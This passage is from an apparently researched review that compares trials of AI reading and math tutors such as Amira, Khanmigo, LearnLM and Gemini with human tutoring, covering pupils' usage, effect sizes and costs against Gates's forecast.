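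The helpers met groups of two to five pupils but did not teach reading. They spent about ten minutes checking in with the children, kept them working during 15 minutes on the program, and ended with a short reflection. Pupils working alone had more time for the software, yet pupils with helpers used it more, by an average of 1.0 minute a week in the first district and 4.4 in the second. They also read 71% and 80% more stories, but these were percentages of very small amounts. The extra use came to about 22 minutes over the whole program in the first district and 98 minutes in the second, and reading scores did not improve in either.

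These trials compare AI alone with AI plus a helper, so they can't show how AI compares with human teaching. Every pupil had access to the software, so they also can't show whether it taught anyone to read. They do show that pupils can receive almost no tutoring even when their school has bought an AI tutor.

Low use isn't inevitable, however. In the 2000–01 trial, pupils averaged 19 hours on the Reading Tutor because an adult took them to a computer lab every day and supervised them. One school in the second district studied by Robinson and colleagues also had much higher use than the rest, averaging 18 minutes a week for pupils working alone and 27 for those with a helper.

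### What human tutors achieve

Human tutoring is also hard to sustain in ordinary schools, but a trial shows that even a low-cost version can help. *Early literacy tutoring and children's reading trajectories* (Jung, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Chapter One, which sends part-time tutors into classrooms for sessions of five to ten minutes. Children still learning to sound out words get about 15 minutes of one-to-one teaching a week, plus about ten minutes of practice a day on a digital platform. When a child catches up, the tutor spends less time with them and more with classmates who still need help.

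The researchers randomly assigned 815 kindergartners in a large southeastern district to Chapter One or normal teaching in 2021–22 and followed them to the end of third grade. On state reading tests, pupils offered tutoring scored 0.15 SD higher in first grade, 0.17 in second and 0.12 in third. Only the second-grade difference was statistically significant. These results include many children who left the program early, usually because they changed schools, and only about 41% of the tutored pupils received all four years of tutoring. The comparison pupils may also have benefited somewhat, because they sat in the same classrooms.

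Chapter One's gains are smaller than the average for intensive human tutoring but larger than Amira's in Louisiana in all three grades. The Louisiana comparison also favors Amira, since it counts only pupils who used the software. Still, the two studies used different tests in different states, and Chapter One's digital practice may have contributed to its results. Chapter One cost $375 to $465 per pupil a year, while comparable tutoring in Massachusetts cost $925 to $1,909.

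Schwartz describes two studies of Chinese kindergartners who read books with a chatbot. The children improved in vocabulary and grammar, but children who read with a parent had better listening comprehension afterward. Neither result shows whether a chatbot or a person would be better at teaching a child to sound out words.

A Boston University trial could give a clearer answer. In March 2026, the university chose Amira from 32 applicants to a competition for AI products ready for independent testing (Boston University, 2026). Its *Study of AI and Human Tutoring for Early Reading Development* will randomly assign first, second and third graders to Amira, one-to-one human tutoring or their usual activities. The tutoring consists of three 30-minute sessions a week for ten weeks, and researchers test the children's reading before and after. Because the research team schedules the sessions over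 video calls, children should get far more practice than most did in Louisiana, so the trial tests the software more than how schools use it. The university is still enrolling families and has not published results.

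## Did Khanmigo and other chatbot tutors match human tutors?

Most trials of chatbot tutors have been in math, the second subject for which Gates gave a date. Pupils already had math practice software when he made his forecast. It could mark an answer wrong and show a prewritten hint, but unlike a chatbot, it couldn't ask pupils how they got the answer and respond to what they said.

### Khanmigo at the deadline

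Pupils who get stuck on an exercise on Khan Academy's website can open a text chat with Khanmigo and type a question or click on a suggested one. Khan Academy set up the chatbot to offer hints and questions instead of answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) paraphrase an exchange with a pupil who had answered 48 to a problem about a triangle. Khanmigo asked how the pupil got that, and the pupil typed "6 x 8." Khanmigo replied that this was the area of a rectangle and asked what came next for a triangle.

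Khanmigo was still a pilot in October 2024, and Newark, New Jersey, was one of the 53 districts trying it. Gates had toured classrooms at the city's First Avenue School that May. The share of Newark pupils who passed the state math test rose from 15% in 2023 to 17.7% in 2024. According to Chalkbeat's *Newark Public Schools receives $25K grant from Gates Foundation* (2024), it was unclear how much Khanmigo had to do with the rise. Khanmigo probably contributed very little, because the pass rate covers the whole district and the pilot that year was at First Avenue, in grades 5 to 8. The school board had agreed in March to share data with Khan Academy for a study of Khanmigo's effects, but by November the district had released nothing, though it had extended Khanmigo to 13 more schools.

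### The Tennessee trial

The first large trial of Khanmigo covered the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Philip Oreopoulos, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Nina Low ran it in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Oreopoulos also co-wrote the review of human tutoring by Nickow and colleagues. Khan Academy did not design or run the study. According to Barshay's article in The Hechinger Report, the schools used the version of Khanmigo released in 2023, so the results are a fair guide to what the software could do at Gates's deadline.

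Pupils who were behind in math already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo available. The other grades continued their usual remedial work. The sessions were compulsory, so the comparison doesn't depend on which pupils chose to sign up.

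The Khan Academy pupils learned slightly more. Oreopoulos and Low analyzed 6,902 records, one for each pupil in each term, and estimated a gain of about 0.06 SD per school year, or 0.08 SD in the second year alone. In the first year, when pupils practiced about half as much, the gain was only 0.02 SD and could easily be due to chance.

These averages include pupils who caught up and left the remedial sessions, about 40% of the group by the end. Oreopoulos and Low scaled up the average gain to allow for the time pupils spent outside the program, and estimate that a full year of participation in the second year was worth 0.14 SD. This assumes that pupils who left got no further benefit from what they had learned there, so the estimate may be too high.

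Khan Academy seems to produce gains of this size without a chatbot. In an earlier study of the site, which Oreopoulos and Low use as a benchmark, Eames and colleagues found that pupils gained 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. At those rates, the Tennessee pupils' 10.8 hours of practice in the second year would alone produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD, and the actual gain was 0.08. However, the trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the chatbot may still have helped a little.

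Khanmigo can't have helped much if pupils rarely used it. The researchers matched the messages of 563 pupils in the second year to records of their exercises. Of these pupils, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practiced, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, Barshay (2026) reports that many pupils tried to get the answer from the chatbot and largely stopped using it when it refused.

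About 39% of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, and another 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Some pupils typed "idk" or asked for jokes. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A tutor that keeps asking questions encourages short answers, so they aren't necessarily a sign of laziness.

Until January 2026, pupils had to click an icon to open the Khanmigo chat. Khan Academy then made the chat open by itself soon after the page loaded, but pupils did not message Khanmigo in a noticeably larger share of their sessions, even when they had made a mistake.

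### How the result compares with human tutoring

Even 0.14 SD is less than half the average gain from human tutoring, about 0.3 SD, but the comparison is indirect. Pupils in the other grades also got remedial math teaching, and in 14 of the 18 schools they used other practice programs, such as IXL and Zearn. The trial therefore measured how much Khan Academy with Khanmigo improved on that help, and the gain would probably have been larger against no help. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to a human tutor, so the trial can't directly test whether the software matches one. Oreopoulos and Low nevertheless write that human tutoring produces more learning per pupil and that nothing in their results suggests software closes the gap.

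The trial is a better test of Gates's math claim. Most of the comparison pupils had the older kind of software, and the Khan Academy pupils did slightly better. But the improvement seems to have come from well-organized practice, which Khan Academy offered before it had a chatbot.

The program cost about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. The $15 covers only the license, because the district was already paying staff to run the sessions. A district that already runs such sessions could reasonably buy the software for the practice alone, whatever it thinks of the chatbot.

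### Khan's reassessment

In 2023 Khan said that AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen." By April 2026, before the Tennessee results came out, he had become more cautious. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said of Khanmigo in Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. "They just didn't use it much." He compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for pupils to come over, which most won't do. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, added that students often don't know how to ask a good question, which is a serious problem for a tutor that can respond only to what they type.

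Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports more than 108 million interactions with Khanmigo since 2023, but says that only around 15% of students with access engage with it.

Khan later objected to headlines that took his remark to mean AI tutoring had failed. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he says he was talking about the first version, which "did not change student learning as much as many of us hoped." He writes that for students who did engage, Khanmigo probed their reasoning and behaved like a human tutor. He also points to gains on state math tests in Newark, but he presents them as evidence for Khan Academy as a whole.

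Khan also found the Tennessee trial encouraging. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he argues for focusing on the gain of 0.14 standard deviations, because the pupils were behind in math and most of the comparison group had other software. Both points are fair. But he describes the figure as the result for pupils who stayed in the program all year, when it is an estimate scaled up from the result for the whole group. It also can't establish that Khanmigo worked, because it includes whatever pupils gained from practice.

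Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo and planned to give the new version to all its partner districts in summer 2026. If a pupil asks for help before trying a problem, the chatbot offers little more than a hint and some encouragement. After a wrong answer, it appears automatically and offers to work through the problem. Khan told Barshay he also plans to count problems that pupils redo with Khanmigo's help toward the correct answers they need.

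A second experiment in Hamilton County somewhat supports this approach. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos and other colleagues gave more than 6,000 middle-school pupils a math practice program, with or without an AI tutor that appeared unprompted. Pupils with the AI worked more slowly but answered more accurately. On a test without it a week later, they did slightly better than the others, according to Chalkbeat, although the difference was uncertain. Pupils may use a chatbot productively when the software makes it hard to avoid, but one short experiment can't show what they would gain over a year.

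### Use of other AI tutors

Pupils neglect many other programs besides Khanmigo, including the AI reading software tested in the trials. Researchers call this the "five-percent problem" because, as a rule of thumb, only about 5% of pupils use educational software as much as its makers recommend. Susanna Loeb, who runs a tutoring research center at Stanford University, told LA School Report that very low take-up was the biggest finding about AI tutors so far (*AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, 2026).

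A math program called Goblins did somewhat better. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes its use by 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. The half of pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end math test than similar pupils who used the program less or not at all. Pupils were not randomly assigned to these groups, though, and two problems a week is a low threshold. Only 6% of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation.

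### AI against human tutors

Low use would explain why Khanmigo added little in Tennessee, but it doesn't show how well a chatbot teaches pupils who do use it. Google DeepMind and Eedi, a British math platform, studied this in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools in the United Kingdom. They reported the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

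On Eedi, pupils answer short sets of multiple-choice questions. When a pupil got the first question in a set wrong, the platform gave help automatically. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a prewritten hint and 74 to get a tutor in a text chat. For each chat session, they also randomized whether a human tutor wrote the messages or Google's model LearnLM drafted them. A human tutor checked every draft before the pupil saw it. The chat looked the same to pupils either way.

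Pupils corrected their mistake 93.0% of the time with LearnLM and 91.2% with a human tutor alone, but only 65.4% of the time after a hint. A harder test was answering the first question of the next set, on a new topic, without help. Pupils did so 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM session, 60.7% after a human one and 56.2% after a hint. The difference of 5.5 percentage points between LearnLM and the human tutors is uncertain, and LearnLM could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

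The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with no changes or only a character or two altered. They found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They most often stepped in because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. One tutor described the model trying to "dig a little deeper" with pupils who had the right answer and only wanted to leave.

This is a strong result for AI as an assistant to a tutor, but it doesn't show that LearnLM could have done as well alone. Qualified teachers corrected nearly a quarter of its messages, often to keep pupils from giving up, which Khanmigo had trouble doing. The trial also measured success on the next question or set, so it doesn't show how much math pupils would learn over a year. Eedi has since launched a second trial with 1,525 pupils in 10 schools over 12 weeks, with an outside math test at the end, according to its *Launched*.

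*StudentBench* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, though with adults preparing for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, rather than schoolchildren. It compared AI tutoring, one-to-one human tutoring over live video and no tutoring. The AI tutors planned the lessons, taught them and wrote the practice problems. Learning gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent, defined as a difference of less than 0.25 SD in either direction. That margin is generous, since the average benefit of human tutoring in schools is only slightly larger. Still, this is the best evidence so far that AI can match human tutors without a person checking its work. It came almost two years after Gates's deadline, and adults preparing for an exam probably need less persuading to study than 12-year-olds in remedial classes.

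Another study reached the opposite conclusion about math. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes AI teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one of the AI tools struggled to give high-quality feedback. Evidence from direct comparisons is therefore mixed, and a good result in one subject or age group may not carry over to another.

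### AI against lessons and unaided study

Other well-known trials didn't compare AI with a human tutor. Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons, one in class and one with an AI tutor built for the course, and randomized the order. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, students learned roughly twice as much with the AI, as measured by a test immediately afterward. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. But the students in class shared one teacher instead of each having a tutor, and the trial didn't test whether students remembered more later.

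In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, Google and Fab AI compared AI-assisted lessons with ordinary ones. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 math classes in grades 7 and 8. Half the classes used Google's chatbot Gemini in half their math lessons for eight weeks in late 2025. Teachers set the goals, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a discussion. Gemini mostly asked questions and rarely gave solutions.

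Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more than the others on a test written by an outside organization, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49. That is close to the average gain from human tutoring. 69% of pupils used Gemini for the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. Unlike in Tennessee, the conversation with the chatbot was a central part of the lesson, and each pupil had a partner. The gain can't be credited to Gemini alone, because it came from the whole arrangement, including the teachers' planning. Pupils who were already good at math benefited most. The researchers' estimates imply that a pupil one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD, similar to the gain among the struggling pupils in Tennessee.

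How students use a chatbot can determine whether it helps them. In the Turkish math trial that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, exam results suffered among high-school students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4. A second version, limited to tutor-like guidance, avoided this harm. Khanmigo withholds answers to avoid it too. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar contrast among 572 University of Nottingham students who studied Esperanto for about half an hour. On a test without AI, students who had used ChatGPT with brief advice on how to learn from it scored 0.86 SD higher than students who could only browse the web, while those who had ChatGPT but no advice scored only 0.09 SD higher.

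Even a tutor built for a course can lower students' grades and participation. In a fall 2025 trial at the University of Maryland, researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI tutor to their classes. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports that, among 2,379 undergraduates, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD compared with other sections of the same course. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities. The university had ordered the study before deciding whether to offer the tutor to all 40,000 students.
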